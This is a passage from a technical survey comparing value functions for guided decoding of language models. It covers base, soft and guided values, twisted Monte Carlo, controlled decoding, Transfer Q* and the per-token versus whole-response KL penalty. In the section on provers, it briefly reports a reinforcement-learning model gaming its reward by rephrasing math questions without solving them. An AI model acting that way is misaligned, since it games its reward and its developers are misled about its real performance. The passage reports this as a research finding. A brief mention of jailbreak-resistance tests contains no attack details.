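The network is trained to predict the reward distribution of base-model continuations, so the base model has to write the ending. The algorithm also discards the prefixes before the switch, because guided tokens followed them. The guided policy writes the opening so that the network trains on the kind of text it will later score. A network trained only on the base model's own responses can be accurate on those and still wrong about the prefixes that guidance leads to. The idea comes from DAgger, a 2011 imitation learning method in which the learner's own behaviour determines the situations it encounters and an expert labels them. Two rounds were enough in practice, and the second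 increased accuracy on validation problems by about one point.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the network outputs a single probability of success and trains with the usual classification loss. For other rewards, it divides the range into bins and predicts a probability for each. A token's score is the average of exp(λ × reward) over the predicted distribution. The network doesn't depend on λ, so the same network works at any guidance strength, which removes one apparent advantage of the base value. The base value keeps its advantage in mixing rewards, because the soft value requires the joint distribution of both rewards, which two separately trained networks don't provide.

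Zhou and colleagues make three criticisms of the methods of Mudgal, Han and their colleagues. First, the score these methods use does not solve the whole-response problem, and Zhou and colleagues give a small tree of choices in which strong base-value guidance settles on the worse branch. Second, the training data come from a fixed set and never include guided prefixes. Third, squared-error regression implicitly treats the rewards as normally distributed with constant variance, which poorly describes grades that are either 0 or 1.

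Only the criticism of the score concerns the target, since a base-value scorer could train on the same mixed responses with the same loss. The mean of Q♯'s predicted distribution is the base value, so one trained network could supply both scores. Comparing these two scores would isolate the effect of the target.

### Twist functions

The same quantity already had a name in statistics. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) treats steering as sampling from a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) φ(y), where the potential φ is any non-negative score for a finished response. Setting φ(y) = exp(λ r(y)) gives π*.

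Sequential Monte Carlo approximates such a distribution with a set of partial responses. At each step it extends every partial response by a token and weights the results, then resamples by copying responses with high weights and dropping those with low ones. Because φ applies only to finished text, a twist function ψ(s) supplies the weights for partial responses by multiplying the base probability of each prefix. The optimal twist, which equals E[φ(y) | s] up to a constant, makes this product match the prefix's probability under the final target. For π*, this expectation is exp(λ V_λ(s)), so the soft value is the logarithm of the optimal twist divided by λ.

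If φ is a yes-or-no test, the optimal twist is the probability that the base model's completion from s will pass it. Meng and colleagues used this probability in 2022 to make a model include required keywords. Their method and soft-value guidance are thus the same rule with different potentials.

Zhao and colleagues also show that the best way to propose the next token, in the sense of keeping the weights as even as possible, is to sample in proportion to π_ref(z|s) ψ(sz). With the optimal twist this is soft-value guidance. The weight on a partial response then becomes

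Σ_z π_ref(z|s) ψ(sz) / ψ(s),

which compares the twist at s with the average twist one token later. If the twists satisfy the soft Bellman equation, every weight is 1, resampling serves no purpose, and a single response is already an exact sample from π*. A weight below 1 means that the estimate at s was too high given what the network predicts one token later.

In the Monte Carlo version, the last weight uses the true reward, so the estimate of Z stays unbiased however poor the twists are. Poor twists do mean that more partial responses have to run in parallel to get close to π*, which takes more computation. Token-level guidance on its own has no such correction, so errors in its scores directly affect the output. Zhou and colleagues chose direct sampling for Q♯ partly to avoid the extra variance that weighting brings.

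The Monte Carlo view also led to a new training method, contrastive twist learning, which raises ψ on prefixes of responses sampled from the target and lowers it on prefixes sampled from the distribution defined by the current twists. Exact samples from the target are often unavailable, so the method then reweights generated responses by their true potential. Zhao and colleagues chose a form of KL divergence that penalises missing any part of the target, hoping to avoid early mistakes that discard prefixes that would have led to good responses.

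### What controlled decoding samples from

An appendix to the same paper examines controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues. Its prefix scorer estimates E[r(y) | s], which would be the optimal twist if the potential were the reward itself. In that case, the sampler should multiply π_ref by the score directly. Controlled decoding instead puts the score in an exponent, as if the potential were exp(λ r(y)), but the right score for that potential is the soft value.

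Zhao and colleagues argue that using the base value is inconsistent because it penalizes drift differently for the current token and for later ones. The base value is the limit of the soft value as λ goes to zero, where the penalty is so large that it rules out steering the rest of the response. But the sampler chooses the current token with a positive λ. They add that it is "not apparent" that the resulting token choices combine into samples from any natural target distribution. They acknowledge that controlled decoding allows λ to be changed without retraining, and suggest that a twist network could do the same by taking λ as an input.

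We can write down the distribution that the choices combine into. Multiplying the token probabilities along a response, with exact base values, gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Π_t c(s_t), where c(s) = E_{z∼π_ref}[exp(λ (V(sz) − V(s)))].

The product runs over all prefixes s_t of the response, and the numerator is π* before rescaling. The factor c(s) is 1 if the next token makes no difference to the base value, and by Jensen's inequality it is greater than 1 otherwise. So base-value guidance samples from π* with a discount at every point where the next token affects the base value. After token B at λ = 2, the factor is (e + e⁻¹)/2, or 1.54, which is exactly the factor by which B's odds are higher under the optimal policy than under base-value guidance. The discount applies equally to B's good and bad endings. There is no obvious reason to want it, except that it comes with a score that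 is easier to estimate.

### Random tool outputs break the formula

The short formula depends on an assumption that Zhou and colleagues state explicitly: a prefix and a token together determine the next prefix. Plain text generation satisfies it, but it fails when a model calls a search engine whose results vary, or waits for a reply from a user. The soft Bellman equation then has an extra average in it:

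V_λ(s) = (1/λ) log Σ_z π_ref(z|s) exp(λ E[V_λ(s′) | s, z]),

where s′ is the text after the token and anything the environment adds. The average over s′ is a plain one because the policy cannot influence the environment, however cheap drift is. It also sits between the exponential and the next logarithm, so the two no longer cancel and the recursion does not collapse into a single expectation.

The short formula gives values that are too high wherever the environment's randomness affects the reward. Suppose a search query returns a useful page half the time, and the reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the model writes next. The query is worth 0.5, like the earlier token whose reward depended on someone else's coin toss. At λ = 10 the short formula gives 0.93, so the sampler would favour the query over a direct answer certain to earn 0.9, assuming the base model gives the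 two equal probability.

A calculator or an unchanging database causes no problem, since the same call always returns the same result. If the grading is random, one can average several grades of each response before exponentiating. Random events in the middle of a response are harder to handle. One can sample several outcomes of each tool call and average their soft values, or learn from the full recursion by training the network on targets computed from its own predictions. The second method is often unstable, and avoiding it was one of the advantages of the short formula. The base value needs no correction, because averaging over tokens and then over tool outputs gives the same number as averaging over everything at once.

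## A third proposal, expected reward under an improved model

The soft value accounts for later steering by changing how rewards are averaged. Another family of methods keeps the plain average and changes which model writes the rest of the response. Since a guided model will write the later tokens, these methods score each candidate by the reward that an improved model would earn from there. With the optimal policy as the improved model, the score is

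U_λ(s) = E[ r(y) | s ], with y completed by π*.

We can call this the guided value. Nobody can sample from π* cheaply, so each method uses a substitute.

### Borrowing a model that is already aligned

In *Transfer Q*, Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) object that controlled decoding scores tokens by what the unguided model would write next, even though the text comes from a guided one. They call this mismatch a distribution shift. Their method, Transfer Q*, uses one of the many public models already tuned on human preferences, usually with DPO. This aligned model completes the response after each candidate token, and a reward model grades the result. The score is the expected reward under the aligned model, with no KL term.

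The objection is correct about base values, but sampling from the base model does not cause the problem, because the exact soft value is also computed from the base model's continuations.

Transfer Q* also samples in proportion to the aligned model's token probabilities, so it is base-value guidance with the aligned model in place of the base model. The one-step improvement guarantee still applies, so with exact values the method achieves at least as much reward as the aligned model. But it also has the original flaw, because each score assumes that the aligned model will finish the response without further guidance.

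Chakraborty and colleagues give two bounds, assuming that the aligned model is the optimal policy for some strength λ₀. In the first, the shortfall from the highest possible reward is at most (1/λ₀) times the KL divergence between the reward-maximising policy and the base model, minus a term for the extra guidance. If a single response is best, that divergence is the negative logarithm of the response's probability under the base model. For a response with probability e⁻⁵⁰, the main term is 50/λ₀, which is uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1 unless λ₀ is above 50.

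The second bound limits total drift from the base model to (λ₀ + λT) × r_max, where T is the number of tokens and rewards range from 0 to r_max. The factor T is unnecessary when the values are exact. The improvement guarantee then limits guidance's drift from the aligned model to λ times the reward it adds, and the aligned model's tilt contributes at most λ₀ × r_max. The total is therefore at most (λ₀ + λ) × r_max for any T.

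If the public model was tuned for a different reward than the target, Transfer Q* reweights that model's completions to imitate a model tuned for the target reward. The score is still an average reward without a KL term. In simulated tests, reweighting the completions achieved a higher reward than using them unweighted.

GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts in each of three setups. Transfer Q* won or tied 70% to 77% of comparisons with the DPO model, and 65% to 67% with controlled decoding. The second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because the methods also start from different models and the version of controlled decoding tested was an approximation without a trained scorer.

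### The order of the targets

For every prefix and every positive λ,

V(s) ≤ V_λ(s) ≤ U_λ(s) ≤ max r(y),

where the maximum covers every continuation that the base model could write. The first inequality is the earlier result from Jensen's inequality. For the second, recall that the soft value is the highest expected reward attainable from s after paying for KL divergence from the base model. The optimal policy attains it, so

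V_λ(s) = U_λ(s) − (1/λ) KL(π*(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)).

KL divergence is never negative, so U_λ(s) is at least V_λ(s). Finally, no average can exceed the largest reward it includes.

The guided value thus exceeds the soft value by the KL term, because it includes the reward gained from later steering but omits the KL penalty for that steering. This difference is easy to miss because three papers use a star for different quantities. Zhou and colleagues include the penalty in their optimal value. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines its optimal value as the plain expected reward of the optimal policy, then uses it in the sampling formula that requires the soft value. Chakraborty and colleagues define theirs as the maximum over all policies with no penalty, which for ordinary text generation is the highest reachable reward.

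### When the overshoot changes the choice

Since a constant added to every score cancels, the overshoot matters only when some tokens need more steering afterwards than others.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to write C or D. C always gives a reward of 0.3. After D, the next token determines the reward, which is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At λ = 2, the optimal policy raises D's success rate from 10% to 45%, with a KL penalty of 0.20 in units of reward.

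| Score | C | D | Probability of writing D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.30 | 0.10 | 40% |
| Soft value | 0.30 | 0.25 | 47% |
| Guided value | 0.30 | 0.45 | 57% |
| Best reachable reward | 0.30 | 1.00 | 80% |

The soft value favours C, and the guided value favours D. Reward minus KL/λ for the whole response is 0.274 with the soft value, 0.269 with the base value and 0.264 with the guided value, so in this example the guided value does slightly worse than the base value it was meant to improve on.

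The result is reversed for the earlier tokens A and B. Guidance with the guided value produces B 68% of the time, compared with the optimal 61%, and reaches 0.614, while guidance with the base value reaches 0.608. For rewards of 0 and 1, the guided value's overshoot is larger than the base value's shortfall when the base model's chance of success is below 1/(1 + e^(λ/2)), which is about 27% at λ = 2. The guided value is therefore least reliable when the base model is unlikely to succeed, because success then depends on a lot of later steering.

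### A pessimistic average removes the overshoot

The mirror formula of Zhang and colleagues recovers the soft value from the optimal policy's own continuations, and it takes two steps to derive. From prefix s, π* gives each continuation its base probability times exp(λ r(y)), divided by exp(λ V_λ(s)). Solving for the base probability gives

π_ref(y|s) = π*(y|s) × exp(λ V_λ(s)) × exp(−λ r(y)).

Both sides must sum to one over all continuations, so

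V_λ(s) = −(1/λ) log E[ exp(−λ r(y)) | s ], with y completed by π*.

Zhang and colleagues call this soft pessimism. After D, the optimal policy earns a reward of 1 in 45% of its continuations and 0 in the rest. The plain average is 0.45, and the pessimistic average is 0.25, which equals the soft value.

The formula holds only for the optimal policy for this base model and this λ. Zhang and colleagues suggest GPT-4o as an example of an optimal policy, but a stronger model is not a reweighted version of a weaker one. If GPT-4o always solved a problem from some prefix, the formula would return 1, no matter how unlikely the base model was to succeed.

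Strong guidance also makes the pessimistic average hard to estimate. At λ = 10, the optimal policy reaches B's bad ending about once in 22,000 continuations, yet that ending accounts for half of the average. A thousand sampled continuations would probably all be successes, giving an estimated value of 1 instead of 0.93.

### Improving the model in rounds

Liu and colleagues build the improved model through iterative value refinement. In the first round, the base model writes four responses to each prompt, and a network learns to predict the final reward from every prefix. The network then guides the model at λ = 2, and the next round trains on the guided responses. Each later round's score is therefore the expected reward under the previous round's guided policy, with no KL term. In Q♯, by contrast, the base model always completes the response, so the training target never changes.

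On dialogue, the average reward was 2.82 after one round, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. On summaries, the second round raised it only from 4.25 to 4.30. These tests searched over blocks of text using only the ranking of the candidates' scores, so the results do not show whether the differences between scores are the right size for token-level sampling.

In *MAVIS*, Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) also train in rounds, for a reason that applies even if the goal is the soft value. High-reward responses can be so rare under the base model that its samples include too few for a network to learn the upper end of the reward distribution, and guided samples include more. In their theory, the value is the previous guided policy's average reward minus its KL penalty, always measured from the original model. They prove that each round improves on the last, and that the policy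 becomes optimal if the values converge to the optimal ones.

The KL term is optional in the practical version. It penalizes drift over the whole response, including tokens before the prefix being scored, whereas the term in the theory penalizes only drift after that prefix. Carleton and colleagues report rewards that match or exceed those of PPO on most objectives. But they kept adding rounds until the method beat the baselines on the test prompts at a similar or lower KL divergence, so the comparison favours their method.

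### Where the rounds end up

With exact values, we can work out where repeated rounds lead. The answer depends on whether the values include the KL cost, and on whether the anchor, the model each round steers, is the original model or the previous round's guided model.

If every round keeps the original model as its anchor and includes the KL penalty in its values, the procedure reaches the optimal policy π*. The scores at the last token are the rewards, so the first round steers that token optimally. The second round's values subtract the KL penalty for that steering, which makes them exact soft values one token earlier. Each later round extends the exact values back by at least one more token, so the sampler generates from π* after as many rounds as the longest response has tokens.

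**Original anchor, plain reward.** The same backward argument shows that the rounds converge, but to a policy other than π*. In the limit, the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the guided policy's probabilities. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) studies this average when the base probabilities are equal, where it is known as the Boltzmann operator, and compares it with the log of the average exponential, which is the soft Bellman equation for the same case. In a two-state problem with a loop, the Boltzmann version had two distinct solutions, and a standard learning algorithm moved back and forth between them. Text never returns to an earlier prefix, so guidance has only one solution, but that solution still leaves out the penalty for moving away from the base model. In the example with C and D,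 the probability of D rises from 40% in the first round to 57% in the second and stays there, above the optimal 47%.

Later rounds can lower the reward. Suppose C leads to 0.8 instead of 0.3. In the first round, the model writes C 80% of the time, and the average reward is 0.73. That round's guidance raises D's value from 0.10 to 0.45, so in the second round the model writes C only 67% of the time, and the average falls to 0.68. The improvement guarantee does not prevent this, because it requires the values and the anchor to come from the same model.

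If the anchor moves, so that each round steers the previous guided model using plain expected reward, the guarantee applies in every round and the expected reward never falls. However, the exponents add up. After n rounds the last token has been steered with strength nλ, and as n grows the sampler's probability concentrates on responses with the best reachable reward. This happens at any positive λ, so the penalty slows the drift but doesn't limit it. Exact soft values would at least make the total effect predictable, since n rounds with a moving anchor would give the optimal policy for strength nλ.

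For A and B at λ = 2, the probability of writing B develops as follows:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original anchor, KL cost included | 50% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Original anchor, plain reward | 50% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Moving anchor, plain reward | 50% | 68% | 85% | 94% | 100% |

It is unclear which of the two plain-reward versions Liu and colleagues used. Their equation for the guided policy keeps the original model as the anchor, but their pseudocode replaces the anchor at the end of each round. The difference already matters in the second round, when both versions write B 68% of the time, but after B the good ending follows 98% of the time with the moving anchor and 88% with the fixed one. Using a moving anchor would also require running every earlier round's value network during generation, since the anchor is itself a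 guided model.

### Provers that are neither too weak nor too strong

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a better model does not necessarily give more useful scores. They score mathematical solutions one line at a time. If the base model almost never solves a problem, its success rate is near zero after both good and bad steps. A very strong model's success rate is high after both, because it can recover from nearly any mistake. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong model's success rates as rewards for reinforcement learning, the trained model learned to rephrase the question without solving it.

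They therefore measure progress with a separate model, the prover. A step's score is the base model's success rate after the step, plus a weight times the prover's advantage, which is the change in the prover's success rate from before the step to after it. Both parts are plain averages, with no KL term.

A convenient prover is the base model with K attempts at each problem, which succeeds if any attempt is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For two steps after which the base model succeeds 10% and 30% of the time, a prover with K = 4 succeeds 34% and 76% of the time, so the gap grows from 20 points to 42. With K = 32, the success rates are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points.

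In beam search with Gemma models, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. A 27-billion-parameter base model also gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from acting as its own prover. For the 9-billion-parameter base model, adding the prover's advantage to the base model's success rates made the search eight times as compute-efficient.

Liu and colleagues found something similar when they tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In their test of only 200 prompts, values learned from an uncensored Llama model raised that model's rate of safe responses from 65% to 86%, while values learned from the safety-trained version raised it to 81%. The researchers suggest that the uncensored model's more varied responses made better training data.

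Part of the prover argument does not apply to token-level guidance. Beam search compares steps that follow different prefixes, so subtracting the value before each step can change which steps are kept. In token-level guidance, all candidates follow the same prefix, so the subtraction shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The theorem in *Rewarding Progress* also assumes access to every possible step, and Setlur and colleagues note that advantages and values give the same update in that case.

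The problem of an overly strong prover does transfer, since the optimal policy is such a prover at high λ. With λ = 10 and rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy succeeds more than 99.9% of the time both from a prefix where the base model succeeds 10% of the time and from one where it succeeds 30% of the time. Guidance by the guided value would score the two prefixes almost equally, although the optimal policy itself multiplies the odds of choosing the better one over the other by 3.

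## Whether the penalty falls on each token or on the whole response

Mudgal and colleagues prove that base-value guidance is exactly optimal when each token is chosen as if the base model will write the rest. Zhou and colleagues prove that it is generally not optimal for the trade-off made in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a language model on human preferences. RLHF weighs the expected reward of whole responses against the KL divergence of whole responses. Both proofs are correct because they concern different problems.

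### Two meanings of "token-level"

The usual names for the two problems are misleading, because a whole-response penalty can also be applied token by token. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, note that the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of its next-token divergences, averaged over the prefixes that the steered policy reaches. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual implementation of RLHF as spreading the penalty across the tokens. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) treats the penalty as a negative reward at every step. Zhou and colleagues also write their objective as a sum of per-token penalties, and its solution is still soft-value guidance.

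The two penalties differ in whether the choice of a token accounts for later steering. When the penalty falls on the whole response, a token is worth more if it leads to prefixes where a little more drift from the base model raises the reward a lot. The objective J of Mudgal and colleagues, which penalizes each token, instead poses a separate problem at each prefix, with values that assume no further steering.

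Despite this narrower objective, Mudgal and colleagues evaluate their method by plotting reward against whole-response KL divergence, which they point out favours PPO, DPO and IPO because those methods optimise that trade-off directly. Token-level guidance still beat DPO and IPO at producing longer replies, so in practice imperfect training can hurt a method with the right objective more than the choice of objective hurts base-value guidance. The tests did not include a soft-value sampler, so we can't work out from them how much the choice of objective hurts base-value guidance.

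### The proof in Value Augmented Sampling

Han and colleagues make a stronger claim. They pose the whole-response problem, maximising expected reward with a cap on the KL divergence, and state that base-value guidance solves it. The proof in their appendix has five steps:

1. Subtract the base model's expected reward from the objective. This is a constant, so the solution doesn't change.
2. Use the performance difference lemma to rewrite the objective in terms of the advantages of the tokens that π writes.
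3. Apply the KL cap at every prefix, with a separate Lagrange multiplier (the price of tightening a constraint) for each one.
4. Consider the decision at a single timestep, and treat the objective as if it depended only on the next-token probabilities there.
5. Set the derivative to zero, which gives the exponential rule with base values as scores.

The first two steps are sound, but the fourth is not. The lemma averages advantages over the prefixes that π reaches, and changing the token probabilities at one prefix changes how often π reaches the prefixes that follow it. This affects how much advantage and KL divergence accumulate at those later prefixes, and the derivative in the proof omits both effects.

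We can put the missing term back. With a penalty of 1/λ per nat, the derivative of the whole-response objective with respect to π(z|s), divided by the probability of reaching s, is

V(sz) − V(s) − (1/λ)[log(π(z|s)/π_ref(z|s)) + 1] + G(sz).

Here G(sz) is the expected sum of the advantages after sz, minus 1/λ times the KL divergence after sz, when π writes the rest. The proof has every term except G. If π is optimal from sz onwards, the later advantages add up to U_λ(sz) − V(sz) on average, and subtracting the KL penalty leaves

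G(sz) = V_λ(sz) − V(sz).

So the missing term is the gap between the soft value and the base value, and including it turns one score into the other. In the earlier example with λ = 2, G is 0 for token A and 0.22 for token B.

The third step also changes the problem. A cap on the whole response lets a policy concentrate most of its divergence on the few tokens that matter, while a cap at every prefix does not. Each prefix's cap also needs its own guidance strength. If two equally likely tokens differ in value by 0.01, λ has to be 50 times as large as for a difference of 0.5 to produce the same divergence. The appendix derives a multiplier that depends on the prefix, but the main text replaces it with a single strength. The resulting rule solves the problem that Mudgal and colleagues posed, but not the problem with either version of the cap.

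### A related shortcut in training

Training code often contains a similar omission. Tang and Munos found that popular open-source libraries added up per-token KL losses and differentiated the sum, which ignores the effect of each token on later divergences. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) likewise notes that a whole-response penalty counts a token's own divergence and all later divergences against it, while a token-level penalty counts only its own.

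Tang and Munos tested the effect by training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to imitate one with 70 billion, using KL divergence as the only objective. The full gradient reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level version. The two models started far apart, so the test provides little evidence about training that stays close to the base model.

This shortcut does not lead to base-value guidance. It drops the later KL penalty but keeps the later reward, because the model being trained writes each response to the end. Setting the shortcut's gradient to zero gives a policy that scores each token by the plain expected reward under that same policy. Repeated rounds with the original anchor and plain reward reached the same limit earlier. In the example with C and D, this policy writes D too often because it ignores the later penalty, whereas base-value guidance writes D too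 rarely.

### The discount on high-stakes choices

For whole responses, the effect of ignoring later steering is the discount that came up in Zhao and colleagues' criticism of controlled decoding. Base-value guidance gives each response its weight under π*, divided by a factor c(s) for every prefix s along the way. Write a(s, z) for the advantage V(sz) − V(s). The factor is the constant that normalises the token rule:

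π(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) exp(λ a(s, z)) / c(s), where c(s) = E_{z∼π_ref}[exp(λ a(s, z))].

The advantages along a response add up to its reward minus V(s₀), and V(s₀) is the same for every response to the prompt. The product of these factors therefore accounts for the entire difference between the two policies.

Each factor has a simple meaning. Take the logarithm of the token rule and average it over the tokens that the base model would write. The advantage averages to zero, which leaves

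log c(s) = KL(π_ref(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)).

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, use this identity, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* proves it too. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, from the base model to the guided one. Base-value guidance is therefore the optimal policy for a different reward:

r(y) − (1/λ) Σ_t KL(π_ref(·|s_t) ‖ π(·|s_t)).

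This reward penalizes a response for how much guidance changes the base model's probabilities at each prefix. After token B at λ = 2, the penalty equals the amount by which B's base value is below its optimal soft value.

When λ times the advantages is small, log c(s) is approximately λ²/2 times the variance of the advantage under the base model. The discount on a whole response is then roughly

exp(−(λ²/2) Σ_t Var[a(s_t, z)]).

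The variance is large where the next token could raise or lower the expected reward by a lot, so base-value guidance steers away from responses that pass through such points, even if they end with a high reward.

Suppose two responses have the same reward and the same probability under the base model. The first passes through ten prefixes where the next token is equally likely to raise or lower the expected reward by 0.1, and the second passes through none. The optimal policy generates both with equal probability. Base-value guidance makes the second 1.22 times as likely as the first at λ = 2 and 3.3 times as likely at λ = 5. The variance formula gives ratios of 1.22 and 3.5.

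Base-value guidance often changes the base model's proportions among responses with equal rewards, which the optimal policy always preserves. For example, a base model might be equally likely to try a safe method or a risky one on a mathematics problem. The safe method always gives the correct answer, and the risky method gives it half the time, depending on the next token. Correct answers by the safe method are then twice as common as correct answers by the risky one under both the base model and the optimal policy, but 3.1 times as common under base-value guidance with λ = 2.

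Base-value guidance's bias towards the safe method reduces errors. It gets the answer wrong 3.2% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the optimal policy at the same λ, but it also drifts further, by 0.20 nats instead of 0.16. Raising λ until the optimal policy also drifts 0.20 nats lowers its error rate to 2.5%.

### When the two policies coincide

An appendix to *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* points out that the two policies are identical when the product of the c(s_t) is the same for every response to a prompt. This is true if the first token determines the reward, because the only choice that affects the reward is then made from the prompt alone, which is the same for every response. It is also true if responses have a fixed length, the base model draws each token independently of the earlier ones, and the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each token, because c then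 depends only on the position in the response.

Ordinary text rarely meets these conditions. For example, once a solution contains a fatal error, the remaining tokens no longer affect the reward and add no further discount, while a solution that is still on track may have several difficult steps ahead.

An uneven discount can still be harmless if it depends on the reward in the right way. Suppose the reward is the number of tokens in a response, and the base model has a 1% chance of stopping at each token, for an average length of 100. Then c is the same at every unfinished prefix, and the discount grows exponentially with length. At λ = 0.005, responses average 164 tokens under base-value guidance and 199 under the optimal policy. But base-value guidance gives exactly the same distribution as the optimal policy at λ = 0.0039, so increasing the strength makes up the whole difference. This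 result does not apply exactly to the length test by Mudgal and colleagues, who used the logarithm of length as the reward, but it may help explain why token-level guidance did well there.

### One step of policy mirror descent

Base-value guidance is also a single step of policy mirror descent, a reinforcement learning method that improves a model in steps, each starting from the result of the last. At each prefix, a step maximises the expected advantage under the current model, minus a KL penalty for moving away from that model. If the current model is the base model and the step size is λ, one step gives base-value guidance, but by changing the weights instead of the sampling.

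*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* treats this per-token target and the whole-response target π* as two different goals for training. A model can be trained towards either one by generating responses from the base model and minimising the square of a single number for each response. For the per-token target, that number is

λ[r(y) − V(s₀)] − log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − Σ_t KL(π_ref(·|s_t) ‖ π(·|s_t)),

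and for π* it is

λ[r(y) − V_λ(s₀)] − log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The first expression subtracts a sum that depends on the path of the response. The second has only the prompt's soft value, which is constant across responses. Each expression is zero for every response when the model reaches the corresponding target. The same work shows that a loss applied to each token separately can also lead to π* if it uses soft values instead of the base model's advantages, so training token by token does not require the per-token target.

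Song and colleagues derived the first expression and proved that its only minimiser is the mirror descent step. They used an approximate version to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. Its average accuracy on the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions peaked at 50.5%, 3.1 to 11.0 percentage points above four other training methods. None of the four was designed to reach π*, and the practical loss involves several approximations, so the result supports the per-token target as a basis for training but doesn't show that it is the better target.

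Training can tolerate the flaw in the per-token target because it takes many steps and re-estimates the values after each one. The derivative of λV_λ(s) with respect to λ is U_λ(s), the expected reward when the optimal policy finishes the response. Increasing λ by a small amount δ therefore changes the optimal policy's log-odds between two tokens by δ times the difference in their guided values, which is a mirror descent step of size δ from the current optimal policy. As the steps get smaller, mirror descent with a total step size of λ converges to π*.

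For tokens A and B with a total step size of 2, the probability of writing B develops as follows:

| Number of equal steps | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| 1 (base-value guidance) | 50% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 4 | 58% |
| Limit of many small steps | 61% |

Base-value guidance takes the whole distance in one step, using values that are correct only at the start.

### Whether a designer might want the per-token problem

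One could reply that the whole-response objective is not the only reasonable choice, and that a designer may prefer to limit drift at each token. Mudgal and colleagues justify a KL penalty by noting that a model that drifts too far tends to get worse in other respects. One very unlikely token can derail a response, so controlling each choice separately has some appeal.

But this reason does not favour base-value guidance over soft-value guidance. Applying a penalty of 1/λ per nat at every token and summing the penalties gives the whole-response problem. Base-value guidance follows only if the designer also assumes that steering stops after the current token, which is false because the sampler steers the next token too.

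Base-value guidance also puts no useful cap on the drift at each token. At λ = 10, with two equally likely tokens, the divergence is about 0.001 nats if their values differ by 0.01 and 0.69 nats if they differ by 1. A designer who wanted a fixed cap would need to adjust the guidance strength at each prefix and use values that account for later steering under the same cap.

The discount on high-stakes choices is easier to defend. If the scorer is unreliable, or if guidance might fail partway through a response, it makes sense to avoid prefixes where a good result depends on more steering. If guidance is about to stop after a prefix, the base value is the right estimate. If it only might stop, the right estimate lies between the base value and the soft value, depending on how likely the failure is. Using the base value at every step amounts to assuming that guidance is about to stop, however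 reliable the system is.

The per-token and whole-response problems become the same if the sampler steers only one token in each response, because the base model then writes everything afterwards and the only KL divergence comes from the steered token. Samplers that intervene at a few selected prefixes are closer to this case than samplers that adjust every token, so the base value is a more reasonable score for them. The difference between the two problems still matters when an early intervention affects which later prefixes the sampler will steer and how much it can gain there.

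## How large the gap is when guidance is weak

Base values are computed as if steering stops after the current token. When λ is small, later steering changes little, so the resulting error is small and can be estimated with a series expansion in λ.

### Mean, variance and skew

Write σ²(s) for the variance of the rewards that the base model's continuations from prefix s earn, and μ₃(s) for their third central moment, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean V(s). The third moment is positive when a few rewards lie far above the average and negative when a few lie far below it. Expanding the exponential in the definition of the soft value, and then the logarithm, gives

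V_λ(s) = V(s) + (λ/2) σ²(s) + (λ²/6) μ₃(s) + terms of order λ³ and higher.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* gives the first two terms and describes the second as the correction that a mean-reward baseline omits. Carrying the expansion one step further gives the third. The earlier token B has a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25 and its third central moment is zero. At λ = 2 the three terms add up to 0.75, and the exact soft value is 0.72.

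The variance term is the net gain from guiding the rest of the response, which raises the expected reward by about λσ² and incurs a KL penalty of about half that. The guided value includes the extra reward but not the penalty, so it is above the soft value by about as much as the base value is below it. Token D at λ = 2 had a base value of 0.10 and a guided value of 0.45. Their average is 0.275, close to the soft value of 0.25.

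The same approximation appears in work on other generative models. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) replaces the log of an average exponential with a plain average to steer a diffusion model. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) studies flow models, which turn noise into data step by step, and finds that in a solvable case, greedy and exact guidance agree to leading order as λ goes to zero.

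Whether a given λ is weak depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every reward and halving λ leaves both policies unchanged, so what matters is λ times the spread of the rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, the λ of 0.2 in the safety experiments described earlier is weak, but the λ of 10 that Zhou and colleagues used for most of their mathematics experiments is not. We can derive that for a success probability p, the series converges only when λ is below √(π² + log²((1 − p)/p)), which is about 3.14 for p = 0.5. At λ = 10 it diverges for every p between 0.01% and 99.99%, so adding more terms does not make it accurate.

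### The exact gap and an upper limit

By the identity from Dymetman given earlier, the exact gap is

V_λ(s) − V(s) = (1/λ) KL(π_ref(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s)).

The log-ratio of the base probability to the optimal one is λ[V_λ(s) − r(y)]. Averaging this over the base model's continuations gives λ times the gap between the optimal soft value and the expected reward, so the gap is large only at prefixes where the optimal policy would continue very differently from the base model.

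If every reward lies between a and b, the gap is at most λ(b − a)²/8. This bound comes from applying Hoeffding's lemma once to complete continuations. The lemma is a standard inequality for the average exponential of a bounded quantity. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, applies it at each step of a process to show that the reference policy is already close to optimal when the KL penalty is heavy.

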